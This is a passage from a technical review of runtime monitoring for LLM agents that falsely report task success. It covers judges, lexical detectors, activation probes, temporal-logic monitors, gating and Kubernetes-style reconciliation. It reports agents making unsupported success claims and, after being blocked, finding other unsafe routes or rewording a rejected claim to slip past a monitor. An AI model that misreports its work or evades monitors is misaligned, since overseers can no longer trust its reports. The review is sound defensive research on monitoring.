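*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how much the judge's instruction matters. Mohammadi planted faults in a simulated support desk and had a small model (14 billion parameters) check every step. It caught all 200 faults that left the agent's reply unchanged, such as a refund without an eligibility check, and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. But the judge rarely checked the reply. One reply ended by claiming that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, though no tool response mentioned a cancellation. The judge went through all six steps, found the procedure correct and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. For three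 of the four invented sentences that Mohammadi used, it caught 1 case in 42.

The transcript contained enough evidence to refute those claims, but the judge didn't compare the reply with that evidence. A larger model might do better, but a general instruction to check the run does not guarantee that a judge will check each claim in the report.

### Counting words instead

Advani also tried a much simpler detector, which counts words and pairs of words in a run, gives more weight to those that are rare across runs, and feeds the numbers to a standard classifier trained on labelled examples. On tasks absent from the training data, it separated false from true successes in tau2-bench with an AUROC of 0.83. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. The detector takes about a millisecond per call, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

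The most informative phrases include "has been", "successfully" and "refund of". This result may be circular, because Advani's definition of a false success requires such wording, while the definition of a true success does not. Advani tested this by training a detector on everything except the closing message. It reached an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.932 for a detector trained on the whole run. This largely rules out dependence on the closing message, but the same tasks could appear in both the training and test data, so the detector may have done well partly by recognising tasks that agents often fail.

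The vocabulary the detector relies on transfers poorly between domains. A detector trained on the airline and tested on the shop, or the reverse, reached an AUROC of about 0.69. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest version recovered to 0.83, while a more complex one got worse. In Advani's data, the labels come from comparing runs with the correct state of the database, so training the detector requires access to the environment even though running it does not.

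On AppWorld, a detector that used the sequence of calls reached 0.95 on unseen tasks. But like the judges there, it was separating false successes from honest failures. The agent's own status field already distinguishes these, since it contains "success" for the former and "fail" for the latter. A monitor has to separate true "success" entries from false ones, and the 0.95 doesn't measure that.

For tau2-bench, Advani also reports how well the detector works when people review only the 10% of runs it scores highest. Its recall is 72%, meaning that those runs include 72% of the false successes, and its precision is 50%, meaning that half of those runs are false alarms. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs, of which 700 are false successes, about the same proportion as in Advani's data. Reviewers would check 1,000 runs, find about 500 false successes and miss about 200. If they reviewed 1,000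 runs at random, they would find about 70.

| Share flagged | Runs to review | False successes caught | False alarms | False successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | about 360 | about 140 | about 340 |
| 10% | 1,000 | about 500 | about 500 | about 200 |
| 20% | 2,000 | about 620 | about 1,380 | about 80 |

The detector would probably perform somewhat worse in deployment, because Advani scored it only on true and false successes. Real traffic also includes honest failures and ambiguous endings, some of which would take up places in the review queue.

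Advani states that the detector finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of review. That comparison is unfair to the judge because its test set had a much higher proportion of false successes. At a 10% flag rate, the judge had a recall of 13% and a precision of 58%, which is possible only if about 45% of its test runs were false successes. A perfect judge that flagged 10% of those runs would catch at most 22% of the false successes. Only about 7% of the detector's test runs were false successes, so flagging 10% could catch them all. AUROC doesn't depend on this proportion, and the detector scores 0.83 on it to the judge's 0.64.

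### Reading the agent's internal activity

A monitor can also use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, on these activations to detect reports that claim or strongly imply a success that the record of the run doesn't support. This target is similar to what Guo and colleagues call upward deception.

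The data consist of 3,210 runs by three small open-weight models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. The report was false in 940 runs. The failed runs use Guo's tasks with broken tools and missing files. For contrast, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write similar tasks that an agent could complete.

At each step, they record the activations at one layer of the model just before it writes its next message. They then combine three parts,

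z = [h₁ ; h_recent ; h_T],

where h₁ comes from the first step, h_recent is an average over the two or three steps before the last (with more weight on later ones), and h_T comes from the final step. The probe computes a risk σ(w·z + b), where w and b are weights learned from the labelled runs and σ turns the sum into a probability. Because the activations come from before the model writes, the probe can estimate the risk of a false report in advance.

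The probe's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93 across the three models. The best judge given the transcript reached 0.83 to 0.84, but the judges were GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, neither of which was strong by late 2026 standards.

Part of the probe's success may come from recognising the type of task. Every false report in the data comes from a task with an obstacle, while 1,431 of the 2,270 accurate ones come from tasks that worked. For both Qwen models, removing the first step's activations reduced the probe's performance more than removing the last step's. The model computes the first step's activations before it has done any work, so they can't reflect what went wrong later. Xu and colleagues think they encode the original requirement, which the probe needs for comparison. The probe may also use them to recognise the kinds of task that tend to end in false reports.

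When the risk exceeds 0.5, the system interrupts the agent and asks it to check whether its evidence supports its progress. It does the same before the agent delivers its report. Across two models and three prompts, the average share of false reports fell from 56.9% to 16.3%. (The paper's abstract calls this a 40.6% reduction, but it is a reduction of 40.6 percentage points.) Instructing the agent to be honest also helped, and combining the two worked best, lowering Qwen3-8B's share to 9.8%. The comparison agents received no such interruptions, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the probe and how much came from just asking the agent to check again.

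The method requires the model's activations at every step. A company that runs an open-weight model can read them, and so can the developer of a closed model, but a customer who uses a model over the internet usually cannot. Xu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters.

### When to read the state as well

None of the three methods can detect a failure that the tool reports as a success. If the hotel's booking tool confirms the quiet room without saving it, the transcript, the words and the activations are the same as after a real update. The experiments here mostly use tools that accurately report what they did, so they don't measure how much this matters in practice.

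Some judges can get around the problem by gathering evidence outside the transcript. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that do this, for example by opening files or querying the environment. The judges in AgentHorizon also had tools, but could use them only to search the recording. A judge that opens the booking and looks at the list of requests is doing a state check, with a language model choosing what to look up.

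Access to the state is therefore worth having when checking any claim about an effect. The check often takes little work. Looking up a refund takes one query, and a company that can do this for all 10,000 runs has no reason to check only 1,000 selected by word counts and miss 200 false successes. Advani likewise recommends direct checks against the environment when the stakes are high.

The transcript is still the better source for checking claims about what the agent read or tried, and it is sometimes the only source, because some services offer no way to look up the result. Detectors that take little compute are most useful when checking a claim takes a person's time. A reviewer who can open only 50 of the day's 1,000 cases will find far more false reports by starting with the highest-scoring cases than by picking at random.

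## What can a runtime monitor decide in principle?

Even a monitor that can read the booking cannot answer every question about it. If the list is empty one second after the agent's report, the write may still be pending. If the quiet-room request is there, a clerk rather than the agent may have added it. Runtime verification gives exact conditions for when a monitor can return true or false, when it has to wait, and when waiting will never help. Most of this theory predates language-model agents and applies to them unchanged.

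### Traces, formulas and three rules

Leucker and Schallhart distinguish a run, which may go on forever, from an execution, which is the finite part that has happened so far. A monitor only ever has an execution. At each step of the trace certain basic statements are true, and four of them are enough for the quiet room:

- *request*: the traveller asks for a quiet room.
- *seen*: a look-up returns the booking with the quiet-room request in its list.
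- *claim*: the agent tells the traveller that it has added the request.
- *held*: the quiet-room request is in the booking's list.

*Seen* requires more than looking up the booking. In the quiet-room run that Li and colleagues print, GPT-5.4 looked up the booking before changing it and got back an empty `special_requests` list. The run ended in success, but a monitor that treated any look-up as confirmation would have accepted a completion claim before the agent had changed anything.

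*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set of infinite traces, and a run has the property if it belongs to the set. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, describes such sets with formulas. It adds a few operators to the usual "not" (¬), "and", "or" and "if … then" (→).

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p holds at the next step |
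| F p | p holds now or at some later step ("eventually") |
| G p | p holds now and at every later step ("always") |
| p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that ("until") |
| O p | p holds now or held at some earlier step ("once") |

Pnueli's logic looks only forwards, and O comes from extensions that also look back. Other extensions attach time limits, so that F[0,30] p means that p holds at some point in the next 30 seconds. With these operators, one can write three rules for the quiet room:

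- Evidence rule: G(claim → O seen). Every claim of completion comes after a confirming observation.
- Deadline rule: G(claim → F[0,30] held). The claimed state holds within 30 seconds of the claim.
- Fulfilment rule: G(request → F held). Every request is eventually fulfilled.

### From a formula to a monitor

The formulas describe infinite traces, but the monitor has to answer from a finite one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define the verdict by looking at every way the trace could continue. For a finite trace u and a formula φ, the verdict is

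- true, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ,
- false, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ,
- undecided, otherwise.

Leucker and Schallhart derive the need for a third value, besides true and false, from two requirements. Impartiality means that a monitor must not return true or false while some continuation of the run could still reverse that verdict. Anticipation means that it must return true or false as soon as all continuations lead to the same verdict. Before the agent has claimed anything, it has not broken the evidence rule, but it still could, so an impartial monitor cannot return true yet.

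Bauer and colleagues also show how to build the monitor automatically. They start with two Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read infinite traces. One accepts the traces that satisfy φ and the other accepts those that violate it. An algorithm removes the states that cannot lead to an accepted trace. The monitor runs both machines on the events as they arrive. If the machine for φ has no next state, no future can satisfy the formula and the verdict is false. If the machine for violations has none, the verdict is true. As long as both can continue, the verdict is undecided.

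Their worked example comes from C++, where a program can start a thread before it has finished setting up the resources that the thread needs. The formula is ¬spawn U init, meaning that no thread starts until initialisation is complete. If *claim* replaces "spawn" and *seen* replaces "init", the result is a monitor for the evidence rule. It has three states. It starts undecided, moves permanently to true if *seen* comes first, and moves permanently to false if *claim* comes first. (The until formula also demands that a confirmation arrives some day, which the evidence rule doesn't. No finite trace can reveal that difference, so both formulas have the same monitor.)

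In the worst case, the size of such a monitor grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but this seems not to matter in practice. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 54 formulas from real projects, and the numbers of states were in the same range as the formulas' lengths.

### Stepping through a trace

Suppose that the monitor receives every change to the booking as it happens, and that a faulty tool confirms an update before saving it.

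| Second | What happens | Evidence rule | Deadline rule | Fulfilment rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The traveller asks for a quiet room | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 8 | The agent sends the update and the tool confirms it, but the list stays empty | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 12 | The agent says it has added the request | False | Undecided | Undecided |
| 43 | The list is still empty | False | False | Undecided |
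| 60 | The quiet-room request appears in the list | False | False | Undecided |

The evidence rule depends only on what happened before each claim, so the monitor can decide it as soon as the claim appears. The verdict depends on what counts as *seen*. If the person writing the rule had counted the tool's confirmation, the verdict would have become true at second 8, while the list was still empty.

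The rule also accepts outdated evidence. If the agent had looked up the booking and found the request there, the verdict would have become true at once and stayed true. If a clerk then deleted the entry and the agent repeated its claim an hour later, the monitor would not flag the claim, since it checks whether the agent had evidence at some point, not whether the booking is right. Replacing O seen with O[0,60] seen would require evidence from the last minute. But the monitor could then never return true for the whole run, because each new claim would need new evidence.

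The deadline rule does concern the booking. Its verdict turns false once more than 30 seconds have passed since the claim, even though the claim becomes accurate at second 60. Because of the G in front, a single late write fails the rule for the rest of the run. To give a verdict on each claim, a monitor of completion reports would drop the G and start a separate check, F[0,30] held, at every claim, which can come out true as well as false.

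### Why no finite trace settles the fulfilment rule

The monitor can return false for the fulfilment rule only if no continuation of the trace would satisfy the rule. It can never do so, because any finite trace can be extended with a step at which the request appears in the booking. The monitor can return true only if no continuation would violate the rule. This is also impossible, because any finite trace can be extended with a new request followed by an empty list forever. The verdict is therefore undecided before the first event and remains so however long the monitor runs.

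Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace a bad prefix if every continuation violates the property, a good prefix if every continuation satisfies it, and an ugly prefix if no finite extension is ever good or bad. These give the standard classes:

- In a safety property, every violating trace has a bad prefix. The evidence and deadline rules belong here.
- In a co-safety property, every satisfying trace has a good prefix. An example is F held, for one particular request.
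- A property is monitorable if it has no ugly prefix. The fulfilment rule is not, because all its prefixes are ugly.

Checking one request at a time lets the monitor confirm that F held as soon as the entry appears, at second 60 in the table. But the monitor still can never return false, which it would have to do to catch unfinished work.

Unmonitorable requirements are common. Bauer and colleagues took their formulas from a survey of specifications in which "an event P must always be followed by an event Q" is a standard pattern. Of the 97 usable formulas, 43 (44 elsewhere in the paper) produced a monitor with a single state that always returns "undecided". A developer who uses the most natural wording to specify what an agent should do has a good chance of writing such a requirement.

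Some monitorable properties are neither safety nor co-safety properties. Suppose an agent must either work or wait at every step until it closes a ticket, or else work forever. Closing the ticket satisfies this property permanently, and a crash before that violates it because the agent is then neither working nor waiting. The property is monitorable because a verdict always remains possible, but monitorability doesn't guarantee that the monitor will reach one. If the agent waits forever, it violates the property, but the monitor never reaches a verdict.

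Alpern and Schneider describe the same divide in terms of what people want from a program. A safety property rules out some "bad thing", which, if it happens, happens at an identifiable point and can't be undone. A liveness property requires some "good thing", and every finite trace can be extended so that it occurs. They prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their example of total correctness, which requires a program to finish with its postcondition true, fits agents closely. The safety part is that the program never finishes with the postcondition false, and the liveness part is that it finishes.

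For an agent, "never report a task as done when it isn't" is a safety property, and "get the task done" is a liveness property. An agent that reports nothing satisfies the safety property, so a monitor can check strictly for false reports of success without showing whether the agent is useful.

### Adding a deadline

The usual repair is to put a time limit on the fulfilment rule:

G(request → F[0,d] held).

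The formula now has bad prefixes, namely all traces in which more than d seconds pass after a request without the entry appearing. Unlike the deadline rule, it measures time from the request, so it also catches an agent that never claims anything.

The repair changes the requirement, and the outcome now depends on the time limit d. In the table, the rule is false with a limit of 45 seconds, but the same request counts as fulfilled with a limit of 90. Some timed-out requests in Li's simulated services take effect after 90 seconds, and a monitor with a shorter limit would declare them failed. The right d depends on how slowly a service can legitimately save or show a change.

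Ending the trace when the agent's run ends would avoid choosing d, but it amounts to allowing the service no delay. Alpern and Schneider turn a run that stops into an infinite trace by repeating its last state forever. This works for a program whose effects end when it does. If the agent stopped at second 12, however, the repeated state would make the fulfilment rule false, even though the booking changes at second 60.

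A softer alternative splits "undecided" into two verdicts. Leucker and Schallhart describe a four-valued logic in which the fulfilment rule is "presumably false" while a request is pending and "presumably true" otherwise. In the table, the verdict would change at second 60. This can help staff decide which cases to look at first, but later events can still reverse either verdict.

### Claims about particular bookings

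The statements so far do not specify a booking. Suppose an agent handles bookings A and B in one session. It looks up A and finds the quiet-room request, then tells the owner of B that the request is in place. Looking up A satisfied the evidence rule, so the claim about B passes. Leucker and Schallhart give a similar example with files, in which the formula G(open → F close) is meant to require that a program closes every file it opens, but closing one file can satisfy it while another stays open.

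The rule needs variables. If b stands for a booking and v for the entry that should be in it, the evidence rule becomes

∀b ∀v G(claim(b, v) → O seen(b, v)),

where ∀ means "for every". First-order logic supplies such variables, and metric first-order temporal logic combines them with temporal operators and time limits. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, present a program that checks logs against formulas in this logic.

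MonPoly negates the rule and searches for values that satisfy the negation, so each result is a violation together with the data involved. One example is a fraud rule that limits each person's withdrawals to $10,000 in 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, so MonPoly prints the day, the total of 12,000 and her name. Charlie withdraws $11,000 in total, but on days 20 and 60, so MonPoly does not report him. For completion reports, the output would contain the booking and the missing entry, which someone needs to fix the problem.

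The search has to produce a finite list at every point, which restricts the rules a monitor can check. Basin and colleagues discuss a rule that a manager must approve every published report within six days. If the search also has to list which manager failed to approve a report, the list is infinite, because every possible name qualifies. The rule therefore has to treat the unapproved report itself as the violation.

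MonPoly also rejects rules that use "eventually" without a time limit, so it would reject the fulfilment rule before reading any log. If a rule has a limit, MonPoly gives a verdict only after it has read the data for the whole time window. If the log had no entries after the agent's claim, the claim would therefore stay undecided, and an operator would have to add regular clock entries. Log size is less of a problem, since the tool checked logs with more than 26 billion events, split into parts, in a study with Google.

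*Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2019) verifies a working monitor for this logic with a formal proof. The monitor uses a simplified version of MonPoly's algorithm. The proof guarantees that each verdict follows from the formula and the stream of events. If such a monitor accepts a false report, the fault must lie in the formula or the events it received.

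### When two histories look the same

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives a condition on which events a monitor must receive. Its system, AgenticRV, collects events from an agent's workflow and tools and passes them to several monitors. Each monitor gets only the fields it needs, for instance to keep passwords out of its records. Removing fields is safe only if the monitor can still do its check.

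Let H be the set of histories that can occur in a given deployment. For a history τ, let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives and b(τ) the correct answer. The view is sufficient if, for all τ and τ′ in H,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⟹ b(τ) = b(τ′).

Ferrando proves that an exact monitor exists if and only if histories that look the same have the same answer.

To prove this, first suppose an exact monitor exists. It always returns the same answer for the same observation, and that answer is always correct, so histories that produce the same observation must have the same correct answer. Conversely, suppose the condition holds. For each possible observation, pick any history that produces it and let the monitor return that history's correct answer. Any such history will do, because they all have the same correct answer.

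Tool responses are not a sufficient view without access to the database. A confirmation looks the same whether or not the database saved the update, but "the quiet-room request is in the booking" is true only if it did. No monitor with this view can be exact, not even the strongest language model available. Wang's equation describes the same problem for an agent after a timeout.

The result depends on H. If the booking tool never confirms an update it has not saved, the history with the unsaved update cannot occur, and the tool responses are sufficient. Anyone who uses a transcript monitor to check claims about effects is therefore relying on the tools to report correctly, and a single fault like the one in AgentDojo's car-rental tool removes the guarantee. The condition also applies only to exact answers. If confirmations are right 99% of the time, a monitor that accepts them will be useful,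 but it will miss every failure that a tool wrongly confirms as a success.

Sometimes the missing fact never appears in the transcript. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop that refunds money only to the original payment method or to a gift card. The agent's earlier calls may not show how the customer paid. The paper's system, Agent-C, lets a rule query the shop's records as well as the call history, which enlarges obs until the condition holds.

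Ferrando tested the effect of an incomplete view in a small experiment. One monitor checked that an agent workflow had approval for an incident before it sent a report about that incident to an outside party, and a second checked the report's text and destination. The scripted runs contained six reports that broke a rule and two legitimate ones. With the full view, the monitors made no mistakes. When Ferrando removed the incident identifiers, the monitors let through a report about incident B because incident A had been approved, just as a monitor can accept a claim about one booking because the agent looked up another. When the approvals were missing from the view, the monitors blocked both legitimate reports. Eight scripted requests can't establish error rates in practice, but they show that a narrow view can make monitors either miss violations or block legitimate reports.

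The source of each event also matters. In the experiment, a statement of approval inside the agent's own message did not count as approval. Likewise, *seen* has to come from the tool or the database, because an agent that writes "I have checked the booking" may not have checked it. AgenticRV orders events by their arrival, so if a look-up arrives after the claim it supports, the agent will fail the evidence rule even though it did the look-up first.

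### Waiting for the future and missing the past

A monitor can thus be undecided for two unrelated reasons. One is that the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet. At second 20 in the table, the monitor has a complete and accurate view of the list, which is empty, but it can't reach a verdict under the deadline rule because the entry has until second 42 to appear, so it has to wait.

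Now suppose the booking system is unreachable from second 12 until second 43. By then the window has closed and the claim is either true or false, but the monitor cannot tell which. If the list is empty, the entry may have appeared at second 20 and a clerk may have deleted it at second 30. If the entry is there, the database may have saved it half a second too late. Waiting longer will not settle either case, but a record of changes with reliable times would. If a service offers no way to read the result, as with one of Li's social platforms, the monitor can never decide.

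If a monitor returned "undecided" in both situations, its operator would not know whether to wait or to look for another source. AgenticRV translates each monitor's output into one of four common values (permit, reject, inconclusive and error), so a failed reading can be reported as an error instead of as inconclusive. If events go missing on the way to a monitor, the system marks the monitor as out of sync and does not let it continue from an outdated state.

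An earlier paper, *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025), proposed that language models could fill such gaps by suggesting what probably happened, with the monitor discarding suggestions it cannot verify. These suggestions may help decide which cases deserve attention. But a guess about an unread booking does not establish which of the two histories that left the monitor undecided actually occurred, so it should not change the verdict from undecided to true.

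### Attempts and completed effects

An agent's update to a booking is an attempt, and the resulting change in the booking is its effect. Ferrando insists on separating the two because a monitor can refuse an attempt, and a refused attempt should be recorded as something the agent tried but not as something it changed.

Reports also have an attempt and an effect. The agent attempts to report when it submits the message "I have added your request", and the effect occurs when the traveller receives it. Suppose a monitor holds back the message because the list is empty. The agent then repairs the booking, looks it up and submits the same message again, this time correctly. If a monitor for the evidence rule reads all attempts, it is already in its false state and can never leave it. A system that blocks every message while the verdict is false will therefore block the correct one too. Ferrando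 calls this fail-stop behaviour and points out that such a block is not evidence against the later request.

The gate should evaluate only the current message, checking for each submitted claim whether O seen holds given everything that has happened so far. Resetting the monitor after each refusal does not work in general, because a reset can erase earlier look-ups that a later claim depends on. A separate audit monitor can record the refused attempt.

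### Preventing a false report

A monitor that reads the booking after the traveller has the message can trigger a correction, but it cannot prevent the false report. Ferrando states four conditions under which a gate does prevent forbidden effects. Applied to completion reports, they are:

1. Every message to the traveller passes through the gate. An agent that can also send emails, or whose words appear on the screen as it writes them, has a way around it.
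2. Nothing relevant changes between the check and the release. Otherwise a clerk could delete the entry in the moment between the two.
3. The gate rejects every false report before release. It can do this without also blocking true ones only if its view is sufficient.
4. If the gate rejects a message, times out or breaks down, the message stays unsent.

If all four hold, no false report reaches the traveller. The proof is by induction on the messages. No false report has been sent before the first message, blocking a message leaves what has been sent unchanged, and the gate releases a message only if it is acceptable given those already sent.

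The fourth condition is a choice between failing closed, where the gate holds the message when it has no verdict, and failing open, where it lets the message through. Failing closed gives the guarantee, but travellers with valid bookings then have to wait whenever the database is down. Most operators would probably prefer to fail open with a warning for a hotel preference, but they might not for a refund.

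The argument covers only safety properties that can be decided when the agent submits the message. The deadline rule doesn't qualify, because the gate cannot yet determine whether the entry will appear within 30 seconds. But the gate can enforce a stricter rule, that *held* is true when the message goes out. It holds the report for up to 30 seconds and releases it once the entry appears. If the entry doesn't appear, the gate returns the task to the agent or replaces the report with one that says the outcome is uncertain. Delaying a report by half a minute does less harm than delaying a payment, so completion reports are well suited to this approach. The gate itself adds little delay. In Ferrando's timings, a guarded tool call with eight monitors that returned immediately took about 1.2 milliseconds, so the database query will account for most of the wait.

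Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C, which prevents agents from taking actions that break rules, on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench. Agent-C checks each tool call before it runs and, if the call would break a rule, makes the model generate another. Compliance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, by about four percentage points for each model. The 100% covers only the rules that someone wrote down. Agent-C also checks only tool calls, and a completion report is usually plain text, so a developer would have to make the agent send its report through a tool call for Agent-C to check it.

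Blocking an unsafe action does not always lead the agent to a safe one. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found runtime monitoring to be the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents, though its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. In one tau-bench study they describe, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. They stress that this result needs replication. If it holds for completion reports, an agent whose false claim about a booking is rejected may reword the claim instead of fixing the booking, and a monitor that recognises only certain phrases would let the new version through.

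## How do orchestration systems keep declared and actual state in agreement?

A gate can hold back a false report about the quiet room, but the list in the booking stays empty until something detects the problem and fixes it. Operators of large computer systems face a similar problem when a program that should be running has stopped. Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs software across many machines, handles this by keeping a record of the intended state and repeatedly comparing it with the actual state.

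### Spec, status and controllers

The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* compares a controller to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off to bring it to the temperature someone has set. The thermostat keeps doing this because the room can cool down again. A Kubernetes controller is a program that repeatedly compares the actual state of software with its declared state and corrects any difference, a process engineers call reconciliation.

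Kubernetes keeps a record of everything it manages in a central database, which programs read and change through a gateway called the API server. Under Kubernetes' *API Conventions*, most records have two parts. The `spec` fully describes the desired state, and the `status` summarises the latest observations of the actual state. Spec fields should describe states, not actions, so a user writes "three copies" rather than "start one more copy".

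Users can usually change the spec but only read the status, and the reverse is true of controllers. The server ignores any status included in a user's ordinary update. Kubernetes' *KEP-2527*, a design proposal, shows why this matters with the example of a networking component that sends traffic to an address it finds in a service's status. The address can be trusted because only a controller could have written it. A spec field called `externalIPs` has nearly the same effect, but untrusted users can write to it, and it ended up in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Automated tools now help check that new interfaces follow the spec and status pattern, according to Kubernetes' *Spotlight on SIG Architecture* (2026).

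### One pass through the loop

Suppose a shop wants three copies of its web server. Kubernetes runs each copy in a pod, a small package of one or more programs. The spec sets the number of copies to 3, and three pods are running until a machine breaks down, leaving two.

1. The controller lists the pods that belong to the web server and counts two.
2. It subtracts two from three and asks the API server to record one new pod. It doesn't start anything itself.
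3. A scheduler assigns the new pod to a working machine.
4. The kubelet, a Kubernetes program on that machine, starts the pod.
5. The controller counts again, finds three, writes 3 into the status and changes nothing.

LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* explains that a controller also replaces a pod that a person deletes by hand. Anyone who wants only two copies has to change the spec.

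### Acting on the current state

A controller could work from events instead, starting one pod each time it receives a message that one has died. If the network lost that message, the shop would have two copies indefinitely, and if the message arrived twice, it would have four. Engineers call this design edge-based because it responds to changes, and the Kubernetes design level-based because it responds to the current state. In an example from the Kubernetes conventions, a user changes a value from 2 to 5 and then to 3. The system doesn't have to pass through 5, so missing that change does no harm.

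Level-based control also makes timeouts much easier to handle. Suppose the request for a new pod times out. If the API server never recorded the pod, the next count gives two and the controller sends another request. If the server recorded the pod but the reply was lost, the count gives three and the controller does nothing. An agent can't tell from the timeout message alone which of these happened, but the controller doesn't have to. A controller that crashes and restarts with an empty memory also recovers by counting the pods.

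All this depends on an accurate count. According to documentation from ApeiroRA, a cloud computing project, re-reading the whole state takes more resources and gives less precise timing than responding to events. Many controllers therefore combine the two by checking the current state when they receive a notification, then using that state to decide what to do.

A loop that keeps correcting errors can also hide their causes. HackerNoon's *Level Triggering and Reconciliation in Kubernetes* quotes a comment that some Kubernetes bugs went unnoticed because the loop kept repairing their effects. The commenter meant this as praise, but an operator who checks only the final state won't learn how often the system went wrong before reaching it.

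### Which request does the status refer to?

If a user has just requested a new version of the web server, a status of "everything is running" may still refer to the previous version. Kubernetes therefore gives the desired state a number, the `generation`, which goes up when the spec changes. A controller that writes a status copies the number it worked from into a field called `observedGeneration`. In the example in Kubernetes' *KEP-1623*, the generation is 12 and the observed generation is 9, so the status is out of date. According to *Maintaining resource status*, in the manual for the deployment tool Argo GitOps Promoter, the status reflects the current spec if the numbers are equal, and reconciliation has not caught up if the observed number is lower.

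The rule is weaker for pods. Kubernetes' *KEP-5067*, which added the field to pods, warns that a matching number shows only that the kubelet has seen the latest request and decided whether to accept it. When the program version changes, the observed generation can update while the rest of the status still describes the old version. Similarly, an agent's confirmation that it has received a change doesn't establish that it has made the change.

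Kubernetes also reports conditions such as `Ready`, whose value is True, False or Unknown. Readers should treat a missing condition as Unknown. These values correspond closely to a monitor's three verdicts. Each condition can have its own observed generation, so readers don't mistake a True from before the latest change for a current one.

### Testing a service instead of trusting that it started

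A program can start and still be unable to do its job, perhaps because it hasn't loaded its data. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes how the kubelet tests for this with a readiness probe. The kubelet sends the program a request every 10 seconds by default, and the pod gets no traffic until a probe succeeds. Three failures in a row stop the traffic again. If the probe itself breaks down, the result is Unknown, and the kubelet takes no action and tries again.

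A probe can detect only the problems its developer wrote it to test for. If there is no probe, Kubernetes counts the result as a success. A web probe checks only the response's status code, so a page that reads "database unavailable" passes if it comes with a success code. A connection probe passes even if the program closes the connection immediately after accepting it. A monitor for agents should especially avoid counting untested claims as successes, and should return "undecided" for them instead.

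Responding automatically to a failed test can also cause harm. Kubernetes restarts a program that fails its liveness probe, a test meant to detect when the program is stuck. If the test is badly chosen and fails whenever the program is busy, the restarts push work onto the remaining copies, which can then fail too. Similarly, if a check wrongly reports that an agent's payment didn't go through, sending the agent back to repeat it could result in a second payment.

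### What Anvil proves

A controller with a level-based design can still fail to reach the desired state. *Anvil* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a common bug in controllers for ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other programs. The controller creates a network address, then a configuration, then the servers. If it crashes after creating the address, the restarted controller checks only whether the address exists and, finding it, skips the configuration step too, however often the loop runs.

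To rule out such bugs, they define a property called eventually stable reconciliation. With G for "always" and F for "eventually", it is

∀d G(G desire(d) → F G match(d)),

where desire(d) means that d is the current description of the desired state, and match(d) means that the system matches it. In words, if the user stops changing the description, the system will at some point match it and will go on matching it. A controller that never gets there violates the property, and so does one that gets there and drifts away again. The condition that the user stops is necessary because the formula sets no time limit, and a controller might never catch up with a description that keeps changing. Since a controller can't tell whether another change is coming, in practice it has to satisfy any description that stays the same for long enough.

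No finite trace can confirm or refute this property, for the same reason that none can settle the fulfilment rule for the quiet room. Developers therefore use Anvil to prove it from the controller's code. They write the controller in Rust together with a proof, and a verifier checks that the property holds in every run the model allows. Sun and colleagues did this for three controllers, which manage ZooKeeper, the message broker RabbitMQ and the logging service FluentBit. Each took about two and a half person-months to write and verify, and needed 4.5 to 7.4 lines of proof per line of code.

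The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The controller can crash, and its requests can fail, any number of times, but these faults eventually stop.
- An action that remains possible eventually happens, so the network can't ignore a message forever.
- Kubernetes' own controllers eventually stop competing with the verified one for the same record.
- The descriptions of Kubernetes and other outside services are correct, and so are the verifier, the compiler and the operating system.

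One of these assumptions failed in practice. In 993 functional tests and 854 crash tests, Sun and colleagues found one bug, in the ZooKeeper controller. The proof was valid, but it relied on a description of ZooKeeper that left out what happens when someone misconfigures it.

The result is also limited by what counts as a "match." For ZooKeeper, the property compares records in the central database, including the number of servers requested, and Kubernetes' own controllers then have to start those servers. A controller could also delete a customer's data along the way and still end in a matching state. Because reducing the number of servers can lose data, Sun and colleagues proved a separate safety property for RabbitMQ, that its controller never does so.

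### When a controller's view is wrong

Two years earlier, several of the same researchers had tested how existing controllers cope with an inaccurate view of the system. *Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2022) presents Sieve, a tool that first runs a controller normally and records what it reads and changes. Sieve then repeats the run many times, each time disturbing the controller at a chosen moment in a way that a reliable controller should tolerate, and compares the results with the normal run. It found 46 new bugs in ten popular controllers, with at least two in each.

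| What Sieve does | What the controller then works from | New bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes it between two updates | A half-finished change | 11 |
| Connects it to a server that lags behind | An earlier state | 19 |
| Pauses its notifications | A state with an intermediate change missing | 7 |
| Nothing that directly causes the bug | Faults that can also occur in normal runs | 9 |

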